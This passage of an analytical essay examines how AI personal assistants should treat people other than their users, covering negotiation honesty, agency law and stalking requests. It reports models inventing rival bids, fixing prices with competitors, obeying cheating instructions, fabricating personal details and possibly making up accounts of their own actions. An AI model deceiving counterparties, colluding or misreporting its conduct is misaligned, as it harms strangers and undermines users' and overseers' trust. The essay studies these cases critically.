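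Both of them would then want to know what had happened. Meta says it keeps a full record of Muse's actions, according to Techlicious. That record is better evidence than Muse's explanation, since Muse may have made up its account of how it read Jason Aten's messages. The record mainly helps the user, but a provider could let recipients request the part about messages sent to them. The buyer could then learn whether a person or a program had sent the message telling him to come.

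A deal is harder to take back than a statement because the buyer may have passed up another keyboard. The sooner the assistant tells the buyer that its user never approved the sale, the less the buyer is likely to lose, though someone may still have to pay for the trip. Robb and his buyer eventually made amends. Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps but says he would consider turning it back on.

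## Bargaining and competing for the user

A partisan assistant is easier to defend in a sale than in a quarrel between friends. Buyers and sellers want different prices, and both know it. A stranger who wants Ruth's car can compare prices, use his own assistant or walk away. So her assistant may push hard for a good price, and the main limit is honesty.

### What a negotiator may keep quiet

Suppose Ruth asks $15,000 for her car but would accept $12,000. The lower figure is her reservation price, the worst deal she would take over no deal. The buyer would pay up to $14,000, and neither knows the other's limit.

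Ruth's assistant may keep her $12,000 minimum from the buyer, but it must not invent a rival offer of $13,800. Both could make him pay more, so the higher price can't be what makes the invented offer wrong. The usual explanation is that the invented offer makes him pay more by giving him a false belief about something he can't check. When the assistant withholds the minimum, he still knows that Ruth has one and can bargain with that in mind.

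American courts draw the line in roughly the same place. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), a tobacco buyer knew that the War of 1812 had ended and the seller didn't. The Supreme Court held that the buyer did not have to tell the seller, but sent the case back for a jury to decide whether he had actively misled him. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm* (1952), the highest court of Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord for allegedly inventing a rival offer of $10,000 a year.

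An assistant can still mislead a buyer by leaving something out, even if everything it writes is true. Ruth's assistant might write that a garage checked the brakes last month but omit that they failed, which would put the buyer in danger. The problem will come up often, because an assistant that has read her repair bills will have information about faults she has forgotten.

Bluffs are harder to judge. "Ruth won't take less than $13,000" is false, but it concerns her intentions rather than the car or the market. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact, but under an official comment, statements about what settlement a party would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. In a well-known 1968 article, *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, Albert Carr compared business to poker, where nobody thinks worse of a player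 for bluffing. The comparison only works if both sides know that bluffing is expected, and someone buying a first car may not know that.

An assistant also has less need to bluff than a person does, because a direct question doesn't fluster it. It can reply, "I don't discuss her minimum, but I'll pass on any offer." It has to give that answer every time, because if it truthfully denied every wrong guess and declined to answer only at $12,000, the buyer would know that was her minimum.

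### One sale, four ways

Any price between $12,000 and $14,000 leaves both sides better off than no sale, and their gains always add up to $2,000. The prices below are invented but plausible:

| What the assistants do | Price | Ruth's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent about their limits and haggle | $13,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Ruth's invents a rival offer of $13,800 | $13,900 | $1,900 | $100 |
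| Ruth's reveals her minimum, the buyer's stays silent | $12,100 | $100 | $1,900 |
| Both reveal their true limits and split the difference | $13,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If the sale goes through, the lie moves $900 from the buyer to Ruth. But the buyer may give up when he hears about the rival offer. If there is a 40% chance of that, Ruth's average gain is $1,140, still more than she gets by haggling honestly, while the buyer's falls to $60. The lie reduces their combined gain by $800 on average. Ruth does better by lying as long as the chance that he leaves is below about 47%.

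When the lie works, Ruth gains exactly what the buyer loses, so putting a weight on his losses prevents such lies no more reliably than it prevented theft. A provider that wants to prevent them needs to ban false statements of fact outright.

One-sided openness is a poor alternative. Li and Shi give an example in which a seller's assistant has the same $12,000 minimum and orders to keep it secret, but reveals it when the buyer asks for the lowest price. The buyer then offers $11,500 in cash, take it or leave it. The assistant agrees to go below the minimum and adds that the seller seems "pretty motivated". These two replies weaken her position in any further bargaining.

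If both assistants disclose their limits, they can finish in seconds. But this arrangement rewards lying. If Ruth's assistant falsely claims that her minimum is $13,600, the midpoint rises to $13,800. Keeping the limit private without lying about it is a safer default because it doesn't depend on the other side's honesty, although it takes longer and some deals that both sides would have liked will fail.

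### Better bargaining and worse honesty

Training a model to bargain well may also train it to lie. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, reports that the company had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to misaligned behavior, including dishonesty, so it left the training out of Opus 4.8. The new model didn't show the same misconduct in a business simulation, but it was easier to scam and negotiated worse deals.

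The simulation, Vending-Bench 2, comes from a company called Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It finds suppliers, haggles with them by email and sets prices. Some suppliers are adversarial, as Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains. The score is the final bank balance. Anthropic ran the new model at two settings for how much it reasons:

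| Model | High effort | Max effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Opus 4.7 also talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

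Honesty explains at most part of the gap. Opus 4.8 also often left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run, and neither has much to do with lying. Andon Labs suspects a memory problem. At max effort, the model wrote about five times as much reasoning as at high effort, so the software had to condense its memory more than twice as often, and the model lost information. At high effort, it earned 27% less than Opus 4.7, compared with 73% less at max effort. Fable 5, Anthropic's next release, also did best at high effort, according to a correction in its *System Card* (2026).

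Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with competitors, though less often than earlier models. In one case it raised the price of its main drinks by about 34% and noted that "the collusion held perfectly". When it turned such schemes down, its reasoning was mostly about punishment, while an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cited ethics more often. An assistant that behaves well only to avoid being caught will behave worse when detection seems unlikely.

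An assistant can be hard to cheat without cheating others, just as an experienced car dealer can spot an invented offer without ever making one. But if training rewards a model only for the money it ends up with, telling a profitable lie is rewarded just as detecting one is. A provider could instead reward the model for catching false claims and penalize it for making them. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business skill while keeping the model ethical.

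Li and Shi cite the change from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 as an example of a general trade-off between leaking secrets and refusing too much. The example fits only loosely, because Opus 4.8 didn't lose money by refusing its owner's requests. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* argues that the missing training probably also made the model easier to manipulate with planted instructions. That would matter to Ines, because a stranger who can trick Ruth's assistant into overpaying might also trick it into revealing her messages.

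### Did later models do better?

AI models have a mixed record when they bargain and compete on a user's behalf. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Fable 5 a step back toward earlier models. Fable 5 made up a lower competing quote to use against a supplier and started cartels, but it still earned less than Opus 4.7, so dishonesty doesn't guarantee higher earnings.

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the model as the company's most aligned to date on an automated behavioral audit. A few days later, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that the model had invented supplier bids, broken truces and ignored refunds in Andon Labs' simulation. According to TechFeed, this happened in the Arena, a version of the simulation in which several models compete at the same location and can email, trade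 with and pay each other. Opus 5 came second there with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. When it ran a business alone, it set a record with an average of $11,182 over five runs.

A broad audit can evidently miss how a model behaves when it has rivals and a balance to maximize. The system cards for Opus 5 and for Fable 5.1, which came out in September, have no section on Vending-Bench, so they help little in judging how either model would negotiate the price of a car.

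Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert something it knows is false if it judges the harm to be low. If Ruth told such a model to mention a bidder who didn't exist, it might well judge that costing a stranger a few hundred dollars was low harm.

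All of this evidence comes from simulations, and the models often suspect that they are in one. Andon Labs points out that a model may excuse its conduct if it believes no real person is affected. A personal assistant can't safely assume this, because its counterparties are usually real.

### A market run by assistants

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested assistants as both buyers and sellers of real goods. In December 2025 Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent with a $100 budget and instructions based on the interview. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's Slack, and nobody could intervene.

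The researchers ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. The deals in one of the all-Opus runs were real, and people brought in their things afterwards and exchanged them. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard that the buyer already owned.

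People with the weaker agents did worse. In the mixed runs, Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was around an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

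Participants mostly didn't notice a difference between the models. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. They also saw the results of all four runs side by side, without knowing which model had acted for them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

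Twenty-eight people is too few to show that users can't tell the difference, and the 17 to 11 split is in the direction we'd expect if they could. Still, it isn't surprising that people missed a gap of two or three dollars on secondhand goods with no obvious market price. The participants were also coworkers trading for fun, so the study is weak evidence about a market in which a large company's agent sells to strangers.

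Telling an agent to bargain aggressively didn't measurably help. Sellers whose agents were told to be aggressive got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After the researchers accounted for that, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Anthropic notes that this is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's instructions do affect how their agents perform. If the quality of the model matters more than the instructions, a user can't make up for a weaker assistant by telling it to bargain aggressively.

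The experiment also shows how easily an agent can invent facts without being told to deceive. One agent, while arranging a day out with somebody's dog, apologized for its slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. The researchers think it was imitating a person chatting online. Another employee's agent, which had been asked to talk like a down-on-his-luck cowboy, told the bike's seller that it had holes in its boots from walking, and got $10 off. Nobody could have taken the cowboy seriously, but if an assistant writing as its user told the same story in plain English, it would be lying to get a discount.

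### Weaker assistants and faster sellers

Stronger models also got better deals in *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which language models negotiated over consumer goods. Each buyer had a budget, and each seller had a wholesale cost. Some buyers' agents spent more than their budgets, and some sellers' agents sold below cost. Ordinary software outside the model could have blocked both mistakes, as it could have in the case of Matt Robb's keyboard.

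Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) studied how agents choose whom to deal with. In a simulated market with 100 customers and 300 businesses, the customers' agents could come close to the best possible results with ideal search tools, but did much worse as the market grew. They also strongly tended to accept the first proposal that arrived. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. A restaurant owner who answers messages after the lunch rush would lose customers to a worse restaurant with a quicker agent.

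People already differ in how well they haggle, and a shy person may do better with a weak assistant than with none. Project Deal didn't test this, because it didn't compare agents with people bargaining for themselves. But a user with a weak assistant may not know that they are at a disadvantage, whereas a shy person usually knows that they are bad at haggling.

Providers could make the gap easier to see. The assistant could show the user what similar items have sold for before it agrees to a price, and tell them when a cheaper model is handling the deal. A provider could also run the same negotiations with each of its models and publish the difference in results. Publishing this may hurt sales of its cheap plan, so the provider probably won't do it unless customers or regulators ask.

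### Forty users and forty tables

Some harms appear only when many assistants do the same thing. Suppose 40 users each want one restaurant table on a Saturday night, and the town has exactly 40. Each assistant tries to hold three so that its user can choose later. The first 13 assistants take 39 tables and the next one takes the last table. The other 26 users get none, even though the first 13 users are holding 26 tables they won't use.

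Suppose a table is worth 10 units to each user, and having two more to choose from adds 1. If every assistant holds one table, the 40 users gain 400 units in total. If every assistant tries to hold three, 13 users gain 11 units each, one gains 10 and the rest gain nothing, for a total of 153. A user who doesn't know their place in line can then expect about 4 units instead of 10. No single user can fix this by holding back, and an assistant that arrives early does better for its user by taking three, whatever the others do.

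Nobody here has lied, and the restaurants' rules allowed it. Russell expects a loyal machine to find this sort of gap in the rules. Few people bothered when they had to phone three restaurants to do it.

With a deposit, holding extra tables would cost money. Each spare table in this example is worth only half a unit to the person holding it, so even a small charge for canceling would be enough to discourage the practice. But deposits are hardest on people with little money to spare, and on people like Ines, who may fall ill on the day. If restaurants waive the charge for illness, assistants have a reason to claim falsely that their users are ill.

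Restaurants could also let people cancel for free until the day before. Assistants are good at remembering deadlines, so they would release most of the 26 spare tables in time for somebody else to book them. A shorter hold, such as 30 minutes, would let Ruth ask her friends which place they prefer without keeping a table empty for a week.

Limits per person work only if someone can count how much each person has booked or bought. One restaurant can't see that Ruth holds tables at two others, but a booking platform used by all three can. The platform would need to know who she is, and it would have a record of where she eats. Assistants might also get around the limit by booking under her friends' names. In the United States, the BOTS Act of 2016 forbids people to get around sellers' limits on buying event tickets.

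Providers could agree on a shared rule that an assistant holds only one table at a time. Any provider that broke the rule would have a better product to sell, and a home-built assistant wouldn't be bound by it. A very large provider has less reason to break it, because its customers would be taking tables from each other. If all 40 users had the same assistant, its maker would have 26 unhappy customers on Saturday night, while 40 different providers would have at most one each.

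The restaurants could instead assign tables by lottery. Each assistant would send a ranked list of tables by noon, and the platform would draw users' names in random order and give each user their highest choice still free. All 40 users would get a table, and no assistant could help its user by lying about the ranking or replying faster. Users would have to decide earlier in the day, and some would dislike leaving it to luck, though a race between assistants is also largely luck from the user's point of view.

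Crowding can also happen among sellers. If many shops' assistants settle on the same high price, every customer pays more. In a 2020 study, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues found that fairly simple pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. A rule against messages between competitors would have stopped some of what Opus 4.8 did, but it wouldn't have stopped these programs from keeping prices high.

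### Bargains that people never get around to

Easier bargaining could also do a great deal of good. The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if rights are clear and bargaining takes no time, effort or money, people can settle their conflicts in a way that achieves all the possible gains, whoever holds the rights at first. Real bargaining takes time and can be embarrassing, so people put up with many things that bother them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025) that AI agents could sharply reduce the effort and expense of searching, communicating and making contracts, though they also warn of congestion.

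Suppose Karim's neighbor practices the drums in the evening. The practice is worth $30 a night to her, and a quiet evening is worth $50 to him. If she has a right to play, he could pay her $40 to practice elsewhere, and each would be $10 better off. But if discussing it costs each of them $15 in time and awkwardness, the $30 total is more than the $20 they would gain together, so he buys earplugs instead. If their assistants could settle it for $1 each, they would be $18 better off in total.

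The drumming would also stop if Karim had a right to quiet, because the drummer wouldn't pay him the $50 he would need to put up with it. But then he would keep his $40. According to the argument, the result is efficient either way, but who ends up poorer depends on who has the right. The argument also measures how much people want something by what they will pay. If Karim had no right to quiet and could afford only $20, the drumming would continue however badly he slept.

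Unclear rights cause more trouble when bargaining is easy. If people can get paid for stopping a nuisance, an assistant could suggest starting one, or threaten to. For example, the neighbor's assistant could mention that she is thinking of taking up the trombone, hoping she will be paid not to. Some things shouldn't be for sale. A woman shouldn't have to pay her former partner to leave her alone, and an assistant that opened negotiations about it would be treating harassment as a right he could charge her for giving up.

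Karim's neighbor may also not have an assistant, or hers may lose to his without her noticing. Many conflicts also involve more than two people. If the drumming bothered 20 neighbors by $3 each, they could together outbid her, but each would rather let the others pay. Assistants could help by collecting pledges of $2 that take effect only if all 20 neighbors sign up. That would raise $40 and leave each neighbor a dollar better off, but one neighbor could still block it by holding out for a better deal.

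Honesty is the hardest assumption to satisfy, because the neighbor gains by exaggerating how much she loves the drums, however fast the messages are. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under fairly general conditions, no voluntary scheme without outside money can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens when neither side knows the other's limit.

Ruth's car shows how a deal that would benefit both sides can fail. In a standard model by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, also from 1983, each side submits one sealed figure, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's figure is at least as high as the seller's. Suppose each side knows only that the other's limit is between $10,000 and $20,000, with every figure equally likely. In the best-known solution, a seller with a minimum of $12,000 asks for $13,833 and a buyer with a limit of $14,000 offers $13,500.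 They don't trade, although both would have gained from a sale at $13,000. A sale happens only when the buyer's limit is at least $2,500 above the seller's.

Assistants could avoid some of this by giving up control of the price. They could ask an independent service to value the car, and each could then privately answer yes or no to that figure. If the valuation is $13,000, both answer yes. Neither side can gain by lying, because the answers can't change the price. Ruth's minimum also stays private. If the valuation is $14,500, the buyer says no and they go back to haggling.

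## Refusing harmful instructions and answering for harm

People have long bargained through human agents, so the law already has rules about what an agent owes to each side. The standard summary of the American rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Judges often rely on it, though it isn't a statute.

Agency begins when a principal agrees that somebody will act for them and under their control, and that person agrees to do so. Suppose Ruth employs a human secretary, Sam. His main duties are:

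- loyalty: in everything connected with the job, Sam must act for Ruth's benefit, so without her consent he can't take a commission from a restaurant or also represent the buyer of her car;
- confidentiality: Sam may not use Ruth's confidential information for himself or for anyone else;
- obedience: Sam must stay within the authority Ruth gave him and follow her lawful instructions.

Suppose Ruth tells Sam to write to Tom's employer and accuse Tom of stealing from the till, which Sam knows is false. The instruction isn't lawful, so Sam has no duty to follow it. If he writes the letter anyway, Tom can sue Sam as well as Ruth. Lumen Learning's *Agent's Personal Liability for Torts and Contracts; Termination of Agency* explains that it would be bad policy to let people escape liability for their own wrongs because they were working for someone else. So Sam has a selfish reason to refuse even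 if he doesn't care about Tom.

Agency law protects Tom and Ines less than this might suggest, because Sam owes all three duties to Ruth. He must keep quiet about Ines's treatment mainly because Ruth told him about it in confidence, and Ruth can release him from that duty. If she tells him to be cold to Tom, that is a lawful instruction.

### What lawyers may not do for a client

Lawyers owe their clients loyalty and confidentiality, but under the American Bar Association's model rules they may not help with conduct they know is criminal or fraudulent. They may still explain the law and the consequences of breaking it. They also may not lie to others about material facts, even to help a client, a rule that is especially important in bargaining.

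Two other rules cover conduct that may be legal. A lawyer may not use means that have "no substantial purpose" other than to embarrass, delay or burden somebody else. A lawyer may usually withdraw if the client insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant, and the client is then free to look for another lawyer.

An assistant could follow similar rules. It could write a one-sided letter to Ruth's landlord, explain what the law allows, and refuse to invent a leak in the bathroom.

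### How an assistant differs from a human agent

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares agency law with how computer scientists think about agents. Both fields must deal with incomplete instructions. If Ruth tells Sam to send a document overnight, he can choose the courier, because the law gives him the authority he reasonably thinks the job requires. An AI assistant has to fill in gaps in the same way. Third parties rely on both human and AI agents, and need to know whom the agent is acting for.

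But software never agreed to take the job, has no money to pay damages, and can't lose a license or go to prison. The rules make Sam careful largely through the threat of such penalties. With an AI assistant, any such threat has to be directed at the user or the provider.

The provider also has more influence over an assistant than an outsider normally has over a secretary. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who asks for a record player under $500. The assistant finds identical ones from two sellers and picks the more expensive one because the provider has told it to favor that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

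Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes an apparent consensus among lawyers that software is not an agent in the legal sense, although some scholars disagree. It suggests that the case for applying agency law might grow stronger as systems become more autonomous. For now, agency law is mostly a source of ideas about how an assistant ought to behave.

### Four proposals for how far loyalty should go

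Riedl and Desai conclude that providers should train an assistant to be loyal to its user except when an action would break the law. They also want it to disclose whom it represents. They are wary of developers who put their own values ahead of the user's. They would consider an assistant disloyal if it picked an expensive record player because its seller campaigns against animal cruelty, when the user had never asked it to consider that.

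Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, also want an assistant to put its user first as long as it does nothing illegal, though they allow exceptions to the legal requirement. If a user rushing to the hospital in a self-driving car asks it to go five miles per hour over the speed limit, the assistant could point out that this is illegal and let the user take responsibility. In response to Russell's story about the delayed plane, they argue that a truly loyal assistant would reflect its user's own manners and values. An advanced assistant might let users set how much weight it gives to other people, above a required minimum and with some hard ethical limits.

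Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes holding conversational AI to the standard of a fiduciary, someone who must act in another person's best interests, as doctors and lawyers must. Such an assistant could refuse "illegal or highly unethical acts". Erickson suggests drawing the line based on how severe and likely a harm is, whether it is sudden or gradual, and whether it falls on the user or on others.

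*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, treats the law as the central limit on what an AI will do for its user. It distinguishes a law-following AI, which is loyal but refuses to break the law for its principal, from an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when that is advantageous, as a drug smuggler might keep to the speed limit. O'Keefe and colleagues expect some people to prefer henchmen, because every limit on an assistant makes it less useful to its user in some way.

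One proposal is for the law to place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. Its proponents prefer law to a company's ethics because voters have some control over the law and courts can settle what it means. They don't ask for perfect obedience to every law. They think the case is strongest for AI that exercises government power, and they are unsure whether ordinary users should face the same requirement.

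### Cruel but lawful requests

Suppose Tom's father died last May. Ruth tells her assistant to book the group's next dinner on the anniversary, when Tom won't want to come, and to send him cheerful photos from the table. She says she wants him to feel left out. All of this is probably legal.

If the only exception to loyalty is for breaking the law, the assistant should book the table. Aguirre and colleagues' approach would do better if Ruth is normally kind, because the assistant could ask her to reconsider. If she is normally cruel, only the minimum weight and the hard limits would protect Tom. Aguirre and colleagues concede that an assistant modeled on its user's values won't restrain bad actors. Erickson's assistant might refuse, but "highly unethical" is vague, and a duty to act in Ruth's best interests isn't obviously a reason to spare Tom. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that law shouldn't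 be the only limit on an AI, so they could support a refusal on other grounds.

The lawyers' rule about embarrassing or burdening people works best in this case. Under it, the assistant may book that date if the restaurant has no other free, but not if the sole purpose is to hurt Tom. The assistant would often have to guess the user's purpose, though here Ruth has stated it. The rule also permits many selfish requests, such as buying the last concert ticket, because the user has a purpose other than disappointing everyone else.

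### Unjust laws

Suppose two men are a couple in a country that punishes same-sex relationships, and one asks his assistant to find them an apartment. If renting it together would break the law, an assistant that is loyal only within the law would have to refuse. The argument from democratic legitimacy is weak here, particularly if the government doesn't hold fair elections. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open which laws an AI should follow and think some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to develop.

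Under agency law, Sam has no duty to follow an unlawful instruction, but he can still choose to help and take the risk. An assistant that automatically refuses such instructions takes that choice away from all its users.

An assistant could compromise by following the laws that protect other people from harm and warning the user about laws that don't. It would help the two men look for an apartment but not help either of them stalk someone. People will disagree about which laws protect others, and a provider with an office in that country might still block the apartment search to avoid prosecution.

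Laws can also permit too much. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI does them at great speed or scale. Reserving three restaurant tables is a small example. Training a model to follow the law also doesn't guarantee that it will. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, objects that designers can't simply make a trained model obey a rule, as they can with ordinary code.

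### Cheating through a machine

The comparison with human agents also raises the practical question of whether people behave worse when software does the job. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in experiments with money at stake.

In one task, people saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on, which meant lying could raise their pay. The researchers had 597 people either report the rolls themselves or pass the job to a simple program in one of three ways.

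| Who reported, and how people instructed the program | People who chose full honesty |
|---|---|
| People reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| A program, with a rule for each roll ("if 3, report 3") | About 75% |
| A program, with a choice of honest or dishonest training examples | About 50% |
| A program, with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, the results were very similar among those who chose to use the program. The researchers think people cheat more when they don't have to spell out the lie. Anyone who turned the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as cheating, which makes the last figure look worse. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead.

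Requests to personal assistants are often more like the dial than the rules, because they set a goal and leave the method open. A user who says "Get me a refund" can benefit from an invented complaint without having asked for one. A provider can reduce the temptation to benefit this way by showing the user exactly what the assistant is about to claim.

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people didn't clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans. When told to cheat as much as possible, three of the four language models complied 98% of the time and the fourth, Llama 3.3, complied 79% of the time. But many human agents reported the rolls honestly, even though refusing lost them money.

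The second task was closer to real life. People earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and a 35% tax on what they declared went to the Red Cross. Here people did ask machines to cheat slightly more than they asked humans to, wanting a machine to declare 82.9% of their income on average and a human to declare 85%. Across the two tasks, humans obeyed roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, while the models obeyed about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task.

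Higher compliance leads to more cheating even if people's requests stay the same. In the die task, 55 of the 390 people, or 14%, told the machine to cheat fully. At that rate, about 141 of 1,000 people would ask for full cheating. Human agents who complied 40% of the time would cheat for about 56 of them, and machines that complied 95% of the time would cheat for about 134.

How much reminders helped depended on their wording and position. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating after any reminder, even a general remark about fairness. In the die task, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 mostly kept cheating unless the researchers ended the user's message with an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. A provider can't write such a ban for every possible lie. The stakes were a few cents, and the exact rates are out of date because the models are from 2023 and 2024 and newer ones may refuse more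 often. The finding about people is more likely to last because it doesn't depend on which model they use.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Providers already write down how their models should treat people other than the user. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. Under the January 2026 version, Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, the business that deploys it and the user, but should still care about the wellbeing of other people it deals with. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. It shouldn't harm or deceive third parties on behalf of the person it works for.

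OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The February 2025 version, which Riedl and Desai discuss, ranks the company's instructions above developers' instructions, and developers' above users'. Under that version, models should by default be as honest with third parties as with users, and shouldn't share private information about people just because it is online.

These two texts differ most on lying. Anthropic's constitution treats honesty as nearly an absolute rule for Claude. In OpenAI's 2025 text, honesty is a default that explicit instructions can override, although other rules forbid helping with crimes such as fraud. On paper, then, Claude better protects the buyer of Ruth's car against an invented rival bid. But models don't always follow these documents. Mythos 5.1, for example, is less honest under pressure.

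Both texts are closer to the rules for lawyers than to pure loyalty or impartial concern. They also leave much to the model's judgment. The companies can revise them at any time, and Tom has no right to enforce either one.

### An ex-partner's new address

Suppose Marcus asks his AI assistant to "find Lena's new address". Lena is his ex-partner, and he may want to return her passport or wait outside her door. O'Keefe and colleagues list finding a target's whereabouts among the ways a stalker could use an AI agent. A capable assistant could search public records or work out the street from a friend's photo in Marcus's messages.

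The assistant's response could depend on what it knows:

| What the assistant knows | What it could do |
|---|---|
| Only the request | Ask what he needs to do |
| He has her passport | Offer to write to her, or to arrange a handover through a friend |
| She has blocked him, and he wants to see who she lives with | Refuse to look for her in any way, and tell him why |
| He has written that he'll make her sorry | Refuse, warn him that going there could be a crime, and suggest someone he can talk to |

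Asking has a weakness, since a stalker can say he has her passport, so the second response doesn't give Marcus the address even if his story is true. If he needs to send her court papers, a lawyer or a professional process server can usually arrange it without his knowing where she lives.

Some arithmetic shows why the assistant should be cautious with everyone who asks. Let $p$ be the share of people making this request who would use the address to hurt someone, $H$ the average harm they would do, and $c$ the inconvenience to everybody else of going through an intermediary. Keeping the address back does more good than harm when

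$$pH > (1-p)\,c$$

If the harm is 1,000 times as great as the inconvenience, this holds whenever more than about one person in 1,000 is dangerous. The numbers are invented, and the indirect route won't stop every dangerous person. But the assistant can follow the policy without accusing Marcus of anything, and can tell him that it treats all such requests this way.

The same policy can hurt someone in danger. If Marcus was violent, Lena might ask her own assistant whether he has moved close to her. She has a much better reason to know, but her assistant can't be sure she is the victim, because abusers also claim to be victims. It could help her ask the police or a domestic violence service to check, and help her plan for safety in the meantime. This would be slower than a search, and she could fairly complain that the rule wasn't written for people like her.

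An assistant that refuses to find someone's address also has to refuse the smaller steps toward finding it. If Marcus asks which café appears in Lena's latest photo, and then which apartment buildings are nearby, each answer looks harmless on its own. An assistant with memory can connect the requests. Marcus could still buy the address from a people-search website, but he would have to do it himself, and some angry people will give up or calm down first.

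### Should an assistant report its user?

Refusing Marcus doesn't warn Lena, and human professionals sometimes have to do more than refuse. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which can mean warning them. The model rules for lawyers allow them to break a client's confidence to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. In extraordinary circumstances, such as a criminal investigation, Erickson would also let a fiduciary AI disclose what its user told it.

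An assistant with millions of users would make many more mistakes than a therapist, who knows the patient and sees a few dozen people a week. Suppose 2.5 million people use an assistant each day, roughly the number who used Muse in October, and 25 of them make a serious threat. If the assistant catches 90% of those threats and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users, it flags about 22 dangerous people and 2,500 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of its reports would be right. The harmless users would include novelists and frightened people describing threats against them.

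A mistaken report can bring armed police to someone's home. If people expect reports, they may also stop telling the assistant about violent thoughts, and it would lose the chance to persuade them to get help. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to report its users to outsiders on its own initiative, at least for now, because Anthropic doesn't think Claude's judgment is good enough.

Reporting a user may still be justified in some cases. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its staff review conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others, and may tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The company had banned the account of the person who later carried out the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but hadn't told the police because it didn't see a credible and imminent plan. The case shows that a high threshold can miss people who go on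 to commit violence, though a lower one would lead to many more innocent people being reported.

It is probably best for the assistant to refuse and urge the user to get help, and for trained people at the provider to decide whether to contact the police. They should contact the police only when there is a specific, serious threat to somebody's life or safety, and users should know in advance that this can happen. An assistant shouldn't report Ruth for tax evasion or for being horrible to Tom, and it shouldn't contact Lena itself, because its message could set off the violence it was trying to prevent.

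### When the user is bound by what the assistant did

If an assistant causes harm, the easiest cases involve contracts. Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes the principal wants it to act, and the principal is bound by what it does with that authority. The principal can also be bound through apparent authority, when the principal's conduct gives the other side reason to believe that the agent may act.

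American law reaches much the same result for software. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets programs make contracts for people who never looked at the deal. So if Ruth tells her assistant to sell her car for at least $12,000 and it accepts $11,500, she may have to go through with the sale, because the buyer couldn't see her limit. A buyer who knew the price was a mistake would have a much weaker claim.

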